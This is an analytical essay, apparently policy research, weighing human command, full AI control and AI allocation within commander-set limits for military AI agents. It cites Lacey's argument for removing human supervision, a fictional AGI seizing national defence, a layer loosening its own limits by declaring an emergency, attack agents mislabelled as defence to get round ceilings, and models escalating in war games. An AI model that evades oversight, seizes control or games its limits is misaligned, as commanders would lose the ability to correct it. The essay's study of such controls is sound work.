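The current public text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires much more than "appropriate levels of human judgment". Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for further input. Operators need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Some systems are exempt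 from this review, including supervised ones that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks.

But the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" and systems that are not weapon systems. In a headquarters with a thousand agents, the first exclusion covers those working on cyber attack and network defence. The second covers most of those that plan and simulate, and probably the layer that moves agents between tasks. The directive might still apply to a planning agent that picked targets for missiles. According to Just Security, it is unclear where agents that propose courses of action fall in the directive's categories. With that possible exception, the main US policy on human judgment in autonomous weapons doesn't apply to dividing AI agents among tasks.

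*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes broadening the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. It argues that people still apply the definition to the drone or missile, when the software commanding it may be selecting the targets. The paper would extend the definition to software that "directs the force". A layer that only sets the number of agents on each task might still fall outside it, because that layer selects no targets. But the paper would also cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", and doubling the number of agents that search for targets could do that. The paper does not propose keeping a human in every decision, and predicts that people will move from being in the loop to supervising on the loop.

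The memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. No report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update quietly. It approved a revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg revealed the changes in June. According to NDTV, the doctrine says that humans now initiate actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Yet the Pentagon was promising that commanders would stay in charge of every decision.

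### What Congress and other governments have proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or shut them down, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not forbid AI from helping to choose nuclear targets.

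The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that they work, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft came from a committee, and the full Senate and the House could still change it.

As reported, these provisions cover force and targets, but not who divides agents among tasks. The rule on records could easily be extended to make the layer log each reassignment, the goal it served and the estimate behind it. An inquiry could then find out why the defenders had only 200 agents on the night the network fell. The committee also proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, while the Pentagon plans to have its own Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm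 up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

International rules are further off. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, and nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and because decisions required consensus, the meeting agreed only to two more years of talks, as Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports. Existing law applies to these weapons, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that it fits them badly because it governs human decisions and machines now make some of the choices. A defender of human command could reply that this is a reason to keep humans making the decisions. The Geneva talks are about weapons that select and attack targets, so even a strong treaty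 might not mention allocation.

### Whether a signature is a decision

A critic could accept all of these arguments and still object that the human commander would decide in name only. Suppose software proposes a division of 4,600 agents, roughly the number that Maven's peak day in the Iran campaign could have kept running. A commander who spent one second on each assignment would need 77 minutes. In practice she would read a summary, ask a question or two and sign, which would make her answerable for a split the software had chosen. This could be worse than having nobody to blame, because an inquiry might punish an officer who could not have known better and overlook the engineers whose assumptions produced the numbers. In the briefing that kolaking reposted, Geiss said AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making", and that could happen even if a human approved every plan.

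Supporters of human command can reply that setting priorities is a different job from placing each agent. A general who orders a division to hold a bridge leaves the position of each rifle to others, but the general still made the decision to hold it. A commander of AI agents likewise has a few decisions to make, for example that the supply network matters more than the radar, that about half the agents should defend, and that none may enter civilian networks. She can make these decisions as quickly for 46,000 agents as for 4,600.

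A commander has made the choice herself if her staff offered three ways to split the forces, each with its main drawback, and she can explain why she rejected two. If they offered one split with a score of 94 out of 100, she probably only approved it. Even with three options, automation bias could make her approval a formality. A headquarters can test the software in peacetime by reversing the priorities. If the commander puts the radar first and the allocation barely changes, something other than her priorities is determining it.

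The comparison with the general has a weakness, because a general's orders reach soldiers through colonels, captains and sergeants, who can refuse an unlawful order and can be tried for what they do. There may be only software between a commander and 4,600 agents. A force could restore the chain of responsible people by putting an officer in charge of each group of agents, so that one major answers for the network defenders and another for the planning agents. This would fit well with Army Cyber Command's present rule that humans answer for every risk.

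Those officers would still have to be awake and authorised to give up agents before anyone could move planning agents to defence during a night-time intrusion.

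## The case for an AI layer setting the allocation

An allocation layer could move those planning agents to defence within seconds, even if no one was awake. Supporters of giving AI that authority argue that human approval takes too long and that no staff can keep track of thousands of agents. They also expect a side that delegates such decisions to AI to beat one that doesn't. Most of them write about fighting in general, but their arguments apply to allocation too.

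### Lacey's argument

*Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026), by a professor at the US Marine Corps War College, makes the boldest version of this case. It claims that in wars after 2030 AI will entirely control operations, at least in the early engagements that decide the outcome, and that any force that keeps humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. In Lacey's view, officers will need to understand war more deeply than before, because they must put what they know into their orders before the fighting starts.

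He bases the claim about AI control on the speed of the fighting. He expects millions of agents to attack and defend networks, satellites and drone swarms at once, and writes that "no human can track this fight, never mind control it." Each agent would decide within the commander's intent, and higher-level agents could override lower ones. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets lost 1,000 drones on the first, agents could reassign some of the other 9,000. If losses in the Taiwan Strait were very heavy, higher-level agents could bring in forces from other regions, or abandon the Strait and look for better opportunities elsewhere. Abandoning the Strait would change the aim of the war, and defenders of human command want to leave that decision to people whom political leaders can dismiss.

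Lacey thinks that having a human on the loop, able to veto the AI's decisions, is fatal because intervening slows the AI down and the enemy will shatter a side that slows down. But a supervisor who never intervenes causes no delay, so his reasoning is a much stronger argument against using a veto often than against having one.

He leaves one decision to humans, whether to start a war, because false alarms have nearly caused nuclear war before. Yet he would let systems defend themselves without authorisation once an enemy attacks, and in his scenario they launch massive attacks on enemy systems within seconds. If software decides whether an intrusion counts as an attack, it may in effect decide whether the war starts.

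After that, the machines follow the commander's intent, which Lacey expects to run to tens of thousands of pages. Officers and AI would write it together, test it in thousands of simulations and keep updating it until the war began. It would have to include moral limits that earlier plans could leave to a human commander's conscience. Officers may struggle to learn enough to do this. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and that deferring to AI erodes it. Lacey's remedy is more demanding military education, which would have to make up for experience that officers no longer get.

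### If AI doesn't match humans at everything

Lacey acknowledges that his claims require artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as humans. If the AI's judgment is never worse than the commander's, including about when a plan no longer fits, human approval only adds delay. If it is sometimes worse, a human can catch some of its errors, and the question is whether catching them is worth the delay.

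Lacey bases his estimate of when AGI will arrive on forecasts by the heads of AI companies, who have a commercial reason to be optimistic. Their forecasts run from 2026 to 2030, and he doubles the longest predicted wait to reach 2035. Even without AGI, he writes, the US military has enough recorded exercises, tests and simulations to train an AI that is nearly as good at war, perhaps "before Christmas". This assumes that such records teach an AI enough about real war. Lacey concedes that AGI systems may collapse when they meet something outside their training data, and an enemy would try hard to create such situations.

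In War on the Rocks, Nichols describes Claude Mythos Preview's uneven METR results. The model wrote software exploits that would take an expert a working day, but it failed a codebreaking challenge. Newer models may have overcome that weakness, but doing "every cognitive task" is much harder than passing any list of tests.

Critics also object that speed helps only if the decision is right. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed again in the war with Iran, even with AI's help. Lacey cites the same campaign as proof of what AI can do, since Maven and Claude helped the US carry out more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days. A large staff could still review strikes at that rate, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Supporters of AI control can reply that people chose the aims in Iran and AI only sped up the strikes.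 If so, that suggests the slow decisions about aims mattered more than the fast decisions about strikes.

An AI layer may be the better choice even if it makes more mistakes than an officer, because a late decision can be worse than a wrong one. Suppose an intruder takes over a fixed share of a network every minute until the right response stops it. An AI layer responds at once and is right 80 per cent of the time, while an officer is right 95 per cent of the time but takes 20 minutes. If a wrong response saves nothing, the layer saves 80 per cent of the network on average. The officer saves 0.95 × 0.60, or 57 per cent, if the intruder takes 2 per cent a minute, and 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent, if the intruder takes 0.5 per cent a minute. The two do equally well at roughly 0.8 per cent a minute.

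The case for delegating fast decisions therefore holds even without AGI. But the officer does better whenever the threat is slow enough, so Lacey's stronger claim that any human supervision loses the war is wrong.

### Too many agents to track

Suppose a headquarters runs 4,600 agents, the rough equivalent of Maven's peak day, and each needs a new task every ten minutes. That requires 460 assignments a minute. If an officer spends 30 seconds on each, the headquarters needs 230 officers working without a break, or 690 over three shifts.

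Hiring more staff might not help. Military headquarters have already grown to cope with more information, which has led to diminishing returns and "a coordination nightmare", according to American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025). The article recommends using AI agents to shrink the staff.

Lacey mentions a finding by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that one person could control 110 drones 97 per cent of the time. At that ratio, 42 people could supervise 4,600 agents. But nobody steers 110 drones one by one, so the finding supports letting software make the individual assignments.

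A commander can set the overall split of agents among tasks in a few decisions, however many agents there are, so their number alone doesn't justify giving those decisions to an AI layer. Its supporters have to show that the right split itself changes within minutes. This is plausible for network defence during an intrusion, but much less so for agents drafting next month's campaign.

### Delegating because the enemy might

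A government that distrusts allocation layers might adopt one anyway because it fears that its rival will. Suppose each of two rivals either requires human approval for large shifts of agents or lets an AI layer make them alone. If both require approval, each has a payoff of zero. If only one delegates, it gains an advantage *a* from being faster and the other loses *a*. Delegation also makes accidental escalation more likely, which lowers each side's expected payoff by *e* if one of them delegates and by a larger amount, *E*, if both do.

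Against a rival that requires approval, delegating yields *a* − *e* instead of 0, so it is the better choice if *a* > *e*. Against a rival that delegates, it yields −*E* instead of −*a* − *e*, so it is the better choice if *a* > *E* − *e*. The table sets *a* at 4. Escalation does little harm in one column (*e* = 1, *E* = 3) and much more in the other (*e* = 5, *E* = 8). Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

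| Side A | Side B | Cheap escalation | Expensive escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Human approval | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| AI layer | Human approval | 3, −5 | −1, −9 |
| Human approval | AI layer | −5, 3 | −9, −1 |
| AI layer | AI layer | −3, −3 | −8, −8 |

When escalation does little harm, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate and get a payoff of −3. Both would have got 0 if neither had delegated.

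When escalation is very damaging, each side does best by making the choice it expects its rival to make, whether that is restraint (0 beats −1) or delegation (−8 beats −9). If *p* is the chance that the rival delegates, delegating yields −1 − 7*p* on average and restraint yields −9*p*, so delegating is better once *p* passes one half. If *E* rose from 8 to 10, restraint would be better whatever the rival did.

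Restraint can also hold when escalation is easy, if the rivals face each other repeatedly and can see what the other did. Suppose one side breaks the restraint and gains 3 once, then loses 3 in every later round because the other side retaliates. It gains nothing overall by cheating if each round matters at least half as much as the one before it. But satellites can't detect whether a human approved a change in software, and a decisive opening battle might leave no later rounds.

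The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why governments care so much about their rivals' intentions. After the Iran campaign, a Chinese military commentary called it "inevitable" that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would embrace AI, according to a newspaper report relayed in *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"* (Loosley, 2026). Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted a rise in PLA commentary on American wartime AI. American advocates of delegation, in turn, point to China.

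### What China has tested and what it uses

Chinese researchers have given an AI supreme command, but only in simulations. In *Virtual commander’s operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, Jia, Ming and Ge (2025) designed a "virtual commander" that imitates how a human commander thinks and acts. They wanted to simulate joint campaigns without human participants, but existing simulations lacked a commander that could make intelligent decisions. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, which apparently describes the same project, Chen reported that the AI operates only in a laboratory at China's National Defence University. Humans keep the real authority at headquarters, and only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA.

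In April 2026 several outlets reported on a system closer to practical use, a "digital chief of staff" for battalions from China's National University of Defence Technology. The researchers tested it in a simulated amphibious landing against five experts with an average of 12 years' service, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, which relays the South China Morning Post. The command team completed its decision cycle 43 per cent faster with the system, which retrieved vital data with over 90 per cent accuracy under jamming. The system also detected that nobody had located the enemy's reserves. Digi24 says it then recommended sending reconnaissance units to find them, while La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) says it assigned the units itself. The press accounts therefore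 don't settle whether the system allocated forces or only gave advice, which is the central question in the dispute about allocation.

The test measured speed and recall more clearly than the quality of the decisions. The developers also acknowledge that the system relies on past data and has trouble with a commander whose earlier decisions it has no record of. Its use in real units is uncertain. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) traces the claim of frontline integration to the developers' own paper in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*. The Post has reported on that journal before, and in Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, a critic argued that the Post had completely misrepresented an earlier paper, which contained no military AI.

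Other Chinese work is also limited to research or training. In *Self Generated Wargame AI* (2023), a preprint from Nanjing University, a language model directed a two-level system of agents, much like an allocation layer. The system beat older kinds of AI in a war game, but the abstract reports no win over human commanders. The PLA's Mozi system covers planning and command from campaigns down to tactics, but *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) describes it as a training tool with humans in the loop. The US Army has similarly used a language model as a higher headquarters in a staff college exercise, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026).

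The PLA clearly wants more AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, which show what the PLA hopes to buy but not what its units use. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect and says that open sources can't be used to measure how far AI has spread through current forces.

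Chinese military writers disagree in public about how much to delegate to AI. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wants algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The PLA's official newspaper favors leaving the final decision to the human commander. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 articles taking this position in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Lim treats this as the institution's official position, which may differ from what officers believe or what Xi Jinping will do. Xi has removed most of his senior commanders and may hope that AI can make up for the loss.

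An AI that sets the allocation may work from bad information. Lim argues that officers who fear the purges will exaggerate their units' readiness, and that the exaggerations will end up in the data behind decision-support systems. An allocation layer using that data would quickly send help to the wrong places. Liu (2026) reports a related concern in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, where the PLA's newspaper is quoted as calling AI models that alter facts to suit a user's biases a "severe threat".

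None of this shows that China lets an AI divide its forces in real operations. But an American planner who believed the headlines of April 2026 might put *p* above one half and delegate in response to a laboratory test.

### A seller's case

Scale AI has a direct interest in who sets the allocation because it holds the prototype contract for Thunderforge, an AI planning system that the Pentagon is testing at its Indo-Pacific and European commands. The company's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) calls speed of decision "a weapons system of its own" and compares it to making three chess moves for each of the opponent's. Tadross and Jonker, who lead that business, call human review of every piece of data a "fatal bottleneck".

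They would move commanders from in the loop to on the loop, and give the systems full autonomy for long periods where jamming cuts communications. Their product for monitoring sensors already includes a small version of an allocation layer. When several sensors raise an alarm at once, the software rates the threats, gives the worst one more camera resolution and bandwidth, and cuts back elsewhere. A commander still decides on courses of action. Lacey thinks this falls well short of what is needed, even though it comes from a company that sells such systems.

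Scale AI writes that the main constraint is now cultural and organisational rather than technical, which is a reason to buy now. But in the same paper, the company calls the standard measures of AI reliability immature and describes justified confidence in such systems as an active area of research. It also warns that a hacked agent could misallocate key assets or produce wrong plans that busy humans approve. These admissions deserve more weight than the sales pitch because they go against the company's interest.

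Scale AI concedes that many of the PLA's systems are immature, but cites the general trend in China as the strongest reason for the Pentagon to put AI agents at the centre of its modernisation. This is an example of the competition argument, which can persuade a buyer even if the rival's system doesn't work.

### Two fast systems

The worst outcome in the table is the one where both sides delegate. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a fictional scenario from Marine Corps University Press, describes how that could happen. An American AGI persuades US leaders that only it can stop China's AGI, and takes control of national defence in May 2030. Within 12 hours the Chinese system responds to the threat, and the two destroy nearly all advanced technology on Earth. The US leaders in the scenario reason just as a player does when *p* is high.

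A real escalation could begin with ordinary reallocations. Suppose each side's AI layer detects how many attack agents the other side is running and runs 10 per cent more. Starting from 200, the number reaches about 519 after ten responses. That takes ten days if staffs review the numbers once a day, which gives diplomats time to ask what is going on, but only ten minutes if the layers respond every minute. Language models have also escalated in some war games, so a layer built on one might add more than 10 per cent each time.

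Supporters can answer that speed doesn't cause the growth. If each layer responded with 10 per cent fewer agents than it detected, the numbers would shrink just as fast. Engineers could also let a layer move agents into defence freely but into attack only with approval, which would keep most of the benefit during an intrusion. These are good replies, but a government can build such rules only into its own layer and could not reliably check what its rival had built.

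## The case for AI allocation within limits set by commanders

A software layer that can move agents into defence freely, but into attack only with approval, already shares the decision with a commander. Supporters of a middle view would handle all allocation this way. A commander would set the intent, priorities, minimums and maximums, and the software would move agents within those limits.

### Mission command for software

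The model for this is mission command, in which commanders leave execution to subordinates but limit their freedom. Wiggins (2025), in the *InterAgency Journal*, writes that commanders use intent, authorities, limitations and risk, among other means, to set boundaries and give subordinates room to act. A captain with orders to hold a bridge until dawn, stay out of the town and report if he loses a third of his company knows which decisions are his. An allocation layer could work from the same kind of order. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) recommends looking for uses of AI that draw on mission command, among other things.

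Nichols goes further in his August 2026 article in War on the Rocks. "I do not use agents. I command them," he writes of the agents he runs at home. He argues that the commander must own every authority and every risk, because an agent ordered into a position does not become answerable for what happens there, as a person would. This also gives lawyers an accountable human. He wants commanders to learn from test results what their agents can do, write intent that stays within those abilities, and build trust by watching how the agents perform when out of contact.

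Calling agents subordinates suggests that they could disobey. Nichols argues that respecting a chain of command takes discretion, the ability to follow a rule or break it, and he thinks agents have it. But a commander who caps cyber attack at 40 per cent of instances wants a system that can't exceed the cap. Nichols's own trust in his agents depends on guardrails, kill switches and limits on their tools. These engineering controls are a better basis for the middle view than the comparison with soldiers. A separate program that blocks any attack agent beyond the cap will work even if the model has misunderstood the commander's intent.

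Limits are also useless to a unit that loses its agents when it loses its link to a vendor's servers, as Nichols fears. He writes that even with a good connection, such agents answer to both the unit and the vendor, "but only one can be the commander." Putting the vendor's model in a closed military data centre solves only part of this, because the data centre is an obvious target and the unit may not be able to reach it. If the allocation layer runs there too, a unit that is cut off loses both its agents and the software that applies its limits.

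Nichols's remedy is for units to control their own models, and Army Cyber Command has taken a step towards this. SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* reports that the command avoided the large commercial models partly to show that it could build advanced agents itself. But Nichols acknowledges that the leading models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and his own agents use one from Alibaba. An American unit that took his advice might have to choose between a weaker model and one trained in China.

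### Three designs for a smaller staff

A commander also needs a staff that can turn intent into instructions for agents. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, the full text of their CSIS study, compare three designs:

- In the Networked Staff, each traditional section, such as intelligence or logistics, keeps a few people and gets its own AI agent. The agents exchange data, and the people review their conclusions.
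- In the Relational Staff, several clusters of agents each produce a complete plan. A human "switcher", probably the commander, compares the plans and chooses.
- In the Adaptive Staff, a small team steers planning agents. Operations agents test and adjust the plans among themselves, and their results feed back to the team.

The Adaptive Staff is closest to the middle view, because people direct the work while agents make many of the adjustments. None of the designs specifies how to divide compute among cyber attack, defence and planning.

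The researchers loaded more than 200 texts on doctrine, military history and sociology into Donovan, a platform made by Scale AI, Strohmeyer's employer. They then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to develop the designs and judge how each would perform against a Chinese blockade, a campaign of missile and other precision strikes, and an amphibious landing. Experienced officers discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten people. The models also scored the designs, producing 90 scores per design. The last column below is the plain average of the three scenarios.

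| Design | Blockade | Strikes | Landing | Published overall score | Average of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 | 4.23 |

The Adaptive Staff leads overall, but its published overall score doesn't match its scenario scores. If each scenario has the same number of scores, one of the figures must be wrong. If the error is in the landing score, the correct figure would be 4.70, and the Adaptive Staff would have won there too. Jensen later wrote in an article republished by American University that the Adaptive Staff beat the alternatives "in each case", but according to the study's text, the Relational Staff won the landing scenario.

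The ranking is weak evidence because nobody built one of these staffs or fought a campaign with it. Language models read descriptions of the designs and predicted which would do well. The differences are statistically significant, which suggests that the models would give similar scores if asked again, but not that the scores are right. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative". An article in Military Strategy Magazine points out that arguments for such staffs depend on language models being suitable for military planning, and the models' own predictions can't show that they are.

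Two of the study's arguments are more useful than its scores. It recommends explicit decision thresholds for the Adaptive Staff, so that the staff doesn't stall while agents wait for more feedback. It also argues that human judgment matters most early in a blockade, when the rules are unclear and one local action could start a wider war. Its examples are the Cuban Missile Crisis and the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders. This suggests commanders should set tight limits at the start of a crisis and loosen them later, whereas Lacey wants the most delegation in the opening battles.

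Jensen and Strohmeyer also doubt that the Pentagon has enough compute to run such staffs in peacetime, let alone in a war. They ask for a study of how much compute it has, how much more it might need and how it could close the gap, but they don't estimate the shortage themselves.

### A sample order

In an invented example, a headquarters with 1,000 AI instances receives an order to keep the supply network running and, as a second priority, to blind the enemy's radar before an air raid at dawn.

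- Keep at least 30 per cent of instances on network defence.
- Put at most 40 per cent on cyber attack.
- Do not act against networks in a new country without the commander's approval.
- Return to the commander if the supply network loses more than 10 per cent of its machines.

At midnight, the layer has 300 instances on defence, 350 on attack, 200 on planning and 150 on simulation. At three in the morning, intruders enter the supply network, and they may move fast. AI now cuts the time needed for reconnaissance and exploit development from months or years to "minutes and seconds", according to Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands Air Forces Cyber (ExecutiveGov, *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*).

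Without needing approval, the layer immediately moves 150 planning instances and 100 simulation instances to defence, which now has 550. Ten minutes later, the defenders trace the intrusion to a rented server in a neutral country. The attack agents could disable the server, but the country isn't on the commander's list, so the layer requests her approval and keeps defending.

At 3:25 the losses pass 10 per cent, and the layer has the duty officer wake her. She has to decide whether to take 200 agents off the radar attack, which would probably delay the raid, or accept more damage to the supply network. Defenders of human command want a person to make this kind of choice between two goals. She delays the raid, and the defence rises to 750 agents. The layer moved 250 agents while she slept, and she made the decision about the 200 whose move had serious military consequences.

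The order in the example also has mistakes. It sets no floor for attack, so the layer could have moved all 350 attack agents at one minute past three and ruined the raid without the commander's approval. It also includes no instructions for when the commander can't be reached. A sensible instruction would be to keep defending and start nothing new. Setting the defence floor as a percentage is risky too. If a missile destroyed the machines running 400 instances, the floor would fall from 300 to 180 just as the headquarters needed more defenders. The commander could fix this by requiring 30 per cent or 250 instances, whichever is greater.

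The freedom an order leaves the layer can be measured as the share of all possible splits that it permits. With four tasks, the layer can choose three shares, and the fourth gets the rest, so the calculation uses cubes. Reserving at least 30 per cent for defence leaves 0.7³, or 34.3 per cent, of all possible splits. Capping attack at 40 per cent rules out another 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, so the order permits 31.6 per cent. Raising the defence floor to 60 per cent and lowering the attack ceiling to 10 would leave less than 4 per cent. The measure is crude because many of these splits would be foolish, but a commander can use it to see whether she has left the layer a narrow choice or nearly a free one.

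The ceiling also stops one form of escalation. In the earlier example, which began with 200 attack agents, two layers kept exceeding each other's numbers by 10 per cent, and the number passed 400 at the eighth response. A layer under this order would stop at 400, even if the rival layer did not.

### Acting first and correcting later

The middle view has an advantage that neither of the others has, because software can respond at once and a human can correct it afterwards. In the earlier example of an intruder who captures 2 per cent of a network every minute, the layer alone saved 80 per cent on average, and the officer, who was right 95 per cent of the time but took 20 minutes, saved 57. If the layer acts first and the officer steps in after 20 minutes only when it has failed, the average is

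0.80 + (0.20 × 0.95 × 0.60) = 0.914, or about 91 per cent.

Against a slower intruder, who takes 0.5 per cent a minute, the combination saves about 97 per cent and the officer alone saves about 86 per cent.

This assumes that the officer can tell when the layer has failed, that the cases the layer gets wrong are no harder than usual for a human, and that a wrong response does no damage of its own. Moving planning agents to defence usually meets the last condition, since the officer can move them back, but disabling a server in a neutral country does not. Commanders should therefore give the layer the most freedom where they can reverse its actions, and require their own approval where they can't.

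The US Army wants something similar from Project Griffin, a pilot for agents that detect and respond to attacks on its networks. The requirements include manual controls, a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*. DefenseScoop reports that the system must also automatically record every action.

### The Army's exercise with industry

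Project Griffin followed an exercise on 27 April 2026, when the Army brought 14 technology and cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for half a day. They came from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In the scenario, a Pacific crisis in 2027, an enemy used AI to launch repeated cyber attacks that adapted to the Army's defences faster than human defenders could respond.

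Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether human involvement should vary with the situation. Under heavy attack in a war, he said, "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime." Eubank told his team to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", a policy on how much risk to accept from agents in different conditions. Both remarks come from Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*.

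A continuum applied to allocation would give a headquarters several sets of limits. In peacetime, the layer might need approval to move more than 50 agents. In a war, it might be free to move any number into defence. Somebody would have to decide when to switch between sets, and if the layer decided, it could loosen its own limits by declaring an emergency.

The exercise shows that Army leaders take the middle view seriously, but it provides no evidence that the approach works. Breaking Defense describes a seminar in which executives made suggestions and officers asked questions, with no detailed simulation and no definitive answers. The discussion covered only defence, and it dealt with which actions agents may take rather than how many agents each task should get. The executives also had products to sell. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports that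 AWS and World Wide Technology won places worth a combined $2.6 million in the Griffin pilot in October. They were chosen from 108 submissions, and nothing suggests that the exercise gave AWS an improper advantage.

By then the Army still hadn't let any agent work alone. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board at the command decides which tasks agents might do unsupervised, and that a human remains in the loop for all of them. In the same article, Eubank said an agent could do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. If so, the humans who check in with the agents each day may have about three months' worth of an officer's work to review. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that Eubank wants to reduce the guardrails gradually and says none of the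 agents has strayed so far.

### When the limits miss the real danger

Critics of the middle view argue that a commander can only write limits for dangers she has thought of. In the sample order, the layer wakes her when the supply network loses machines. An intruder who changed the delivery records could send ammunition to the wrong depot without disabling any machines, so the layer would not wake her. Or the government might agree to a ceasefire overnight while the layer keeps hundreds of agents preparing an attack that its limits still allow.

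The commander's intent could cover these cases, because a layer that understood the purpose of the order would treat false delivery records as a threat to supply. But the commander would then depend on the layer's judgment again, which is the problem that limits were supposed to solve. Telling the layer to wake her whenever something unusual happens has the same weakness, since the layer must recognise what is unusual.

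Simpler precautions work better. The limits could expire after 12 hours unless an officer renews them, and a ceasefire could automatically suspend all attack work. Headquarters can also practise, and CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a study of AI agents in cyber strategy, calls for exercises that vary the warning time, the sequence of attacks and the risk of escalation. Practice would reveal many gaps, but never all. A human commander would also miss some surprises, especially at night, so the objection counts against the middle view only where a person would have noticed the danger in time.

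### Whoever writes the defaults

Another objection is that busy commanders will keep whatever limits come with the software. If 100 headquarters, each with 1,000 instances, leave the attack ceiling at its preset value, raising that value by one percentage point permits 1,000 more attack agents across the army. The engineer who sets it, like one who chooses a simulation's assumptions, could then have more influence than any of the commanders. Jensen and Strohmeyer similarly warn that the way a company trains a model could influence a staff's decisions as much as a well-made briefing slide.

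The software could come without preset limits and not run until a named officer enters them. That would force a decision, although some officers would copy another unit's numbers. Senior commanders could also set the defaults openly, require reasons for any change, and review the defaults after each exercise. They would then hold the power that critics worry about, but they already set rules for the units below them. The objection is a good reason to keep vendors and technicians from setting the defaults, but a weaker reason to have no limits.

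Commanders would find definitions harder to control than numbers. An agent that enters an enemy server to find the source of an intrusion could count as either defence or attack. If the software labels it as defence, the 40 per cent ceiling doesn't apply, and the layer could run hundreds of such agents without breaking the order. A commander who checks the percentages but not the labels wouldn't notice.

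### What the three views disagree about

Four disputed questions divide the supporters of human command, AI control and AI control within limits:

- Can anyone calculate the right division? If theory or experiments with groups of AI agents can show which split best serves a goal, commanders could state their priorities and leave the numbers to software. If not, a floor of 30 per cent is as much a guess as an AI layer's choice.
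- Are forecasts from simulated battles reliable? A layer can act on a bad forecast within seconds, while a commander at least has the chance to doubt it.
- How do AI models behave in war games? If they tend to escalate, commanders need tight limits on attack, and giving a layer free control would be dangerous. If they are as restrained as experienced officers, the case for those limits is weaker.
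- Can humans check what AI systems tell them? The sample order works only if a commander woken at 3:25 can judge within minutes whether the layer has described the situation correctly. If she can't, her approval adds a delay and little else.

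## Whether the division of AI agents can be calculated

Software can easily calculate the best division of agents if someone specifies how much each task matters and how much it gains from extra agents. Some mistakes in these inputs barely affect the result, while others ruin it. An enemy who can do the same calculation may be able to guess the division.

### A worked example

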